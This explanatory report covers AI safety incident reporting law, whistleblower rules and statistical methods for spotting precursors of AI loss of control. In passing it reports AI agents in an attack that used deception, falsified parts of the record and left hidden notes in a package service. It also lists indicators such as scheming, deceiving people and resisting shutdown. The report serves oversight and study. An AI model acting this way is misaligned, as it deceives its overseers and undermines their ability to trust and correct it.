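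*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law misses such cases. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the fourth has several conditions that are hard to prove. The Hugging Face attack caused no injuries and only limited financial loss, so it was doubtful whether it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR later found that agents had falsified parts of the record, which strengthens the case that they used deception but does not settle whether the attack demonstrated that higher risk. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

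Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. They would require rapid reports only for the most severe incidents. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because California requires little more in a report than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

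A lower threshold would produce many trivial reports, but the older reporting systems suggest that governments can cope with them. NASA handles more than 100,000 reports a year, and NRC analysts discard 85% of the reports they receive at the first stage. The burden on developers is a stronger objection, but simpler forms for minor incidents would reduce it.

Since the attack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the law, Ziosi (2026) likewise says that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

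The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. They must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore have to be reported even though nobody was hurt. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena expected the European AI Office to start receiving such information soon, and noted that the Act allows the office to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

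Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains a package service and notices agents leaving notes in it might not be covered. Older California law still protects any employee who reports a violation, but that helps little if the danger doesn't involve a violation.

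### Looking for warnings across society

Some warnings come from outside any one company. Sentinel, a group of forecasters, scans the news for early signs of global catastrophes and publishes regular assessments. This kind of scanning can connect events that look minor on their own, such as odd packages in a software repository and strange posts on a neglected wiki. It relies on public information, so it would probably not have found OpenAI's message board in May.

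The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, describes seven kinds of behaviour that might signal progress towards a loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend;
- manipulating people;
- deceiving them;
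- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation;
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time.

Researchers have already seen some of these indicators, in experiments or in real use. That makes the list more credible, but a single new example is no longer much of a warning. To be more useful, each indicator should be graded, for example by how often the behaviour occurs, how much harm it could do and whether it happens outside tests. Analysts would also need to know whether the behaviour was becoming more common.

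### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose a company averages one serious precursor a quarter and raises an alarm in any quarter with five or more. If precursors are independent and occur at an average rate of λ per quarter, the chance of exactly n in a quarter is:

P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) ÷ n!

With λ = 1, the chance of five or more in a quarter is about 0.4%, so the company would have a false alarm about once in 70 years. But if the danger grows and the rate doubles to two a quarter, the chance of an alarm is still only about 5% a quarter. The alarm would take nearly five years to go off on average, and by then the company might have replaced its agents several times.

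| | Alarm at | Quarters with a false alarm | Quarters in which a doubled rate is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One company** | 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| **One company, more sensitive alarm** | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| **Ten similar companies, pooled** | 20 | 0.3% | 53% |

A more sensitive alarm detects a doubling sooner but produces a false alarm about every three years. Pooling the data works much better. If ten companies combine their counts and the rate doubles at all of them, they have more than a 50% chance of noticing the increase in the first quarter, with no more false alarms than before.

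Pooling helps most when the cause is shared, such as a new model that all ten companies use. If the rate doubles at only one of them, the pooled total rises from 10 to 11 and sets off the alarm in fewer than 1% of quarters. Companies should therefore also keep watching their own counts.

Nuclear regulators face the same problem even with decades of data. Hunter reports 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, which equals the highest three-year total in the program's history. The NRC found no statistically significant trend over the decade, but the generators may still have become less reliable, because its test could easily miss a moderate change.

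Grading precursors by severity shows differences in risk that a simple count misses. The NRC recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others.

One or two events can dominate a total weighted by severity, so it can rise sharply after a single bad event and fall the next year without any change in the underlying danger. A company can look for trends in the many minor precursors and investigate every severe one as soon as it occurs.

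### What monitoring misses

Some disasters, such as a faulty update that makes every copy of an agent fail at once, may have no precursors that better monitoring could detect. Protecting against them requires measures put in place beforehand, such as gradual releases and separate backups.

Other disasters have precursors that no detector recognises. Hunter reports that the NRC found no new ways for plant components to fail, as one would hope after engineers had studied the equipment for decades. Agents change much faster, and a detector built for stolen credentials may miss messages in a package service. Monitors that flag anything unusual can help, but they may also flag many harmless changes in a new model's behaviour. The Good–Turing method can estimate how often surprises occur, but only among incidents that someone notices.

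A change in the number of reports can also be mistaken for a change in risk. NASA received 107,879 aviation reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is not evidence that each flight became safer. Nor was the lack of reports to the FAA in 1975 evidence that flying was safe. If California's first annual summary lists no critical safety incidents, that will be very weak evidence that agents are safe, because the threshold is so high. If a company starts finding 40% of its near misses instead of 20%, its count will double even though the danger is the same.

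A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by searching the same records with two independent methods. Suppose automated monitoring finds 40 incidents and a manual review finds 30, with 12 appearing in both. Monitoring found 12 of the review's 30 incidents, or 40%, so the 40 it found are probably about 40% of the total. That suggests a total of about 100 incidents, of which the two methods together found 58. If both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

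A warning may also fail to reach everyone who needs it, as when United Airlines told only its own staff about the October 1974 incident, or people may see it and let the activity continue, as some did at OpenAI. More data does not solve either problem. Mission Local notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so their report on the agents' behaviour could not explain why the tests continued.

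Even nuclear plants, with decades of practice, sometimes fail to fix problems they already know about. When the NRC reviewed the inspection findings that contributed most to the risk of accident precursors, the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programs for correcting known problems. An AI company could run a similar check on itself by recording how long each serious warning takes to reach someone who can stop the agents, and how long that person takes to decide.
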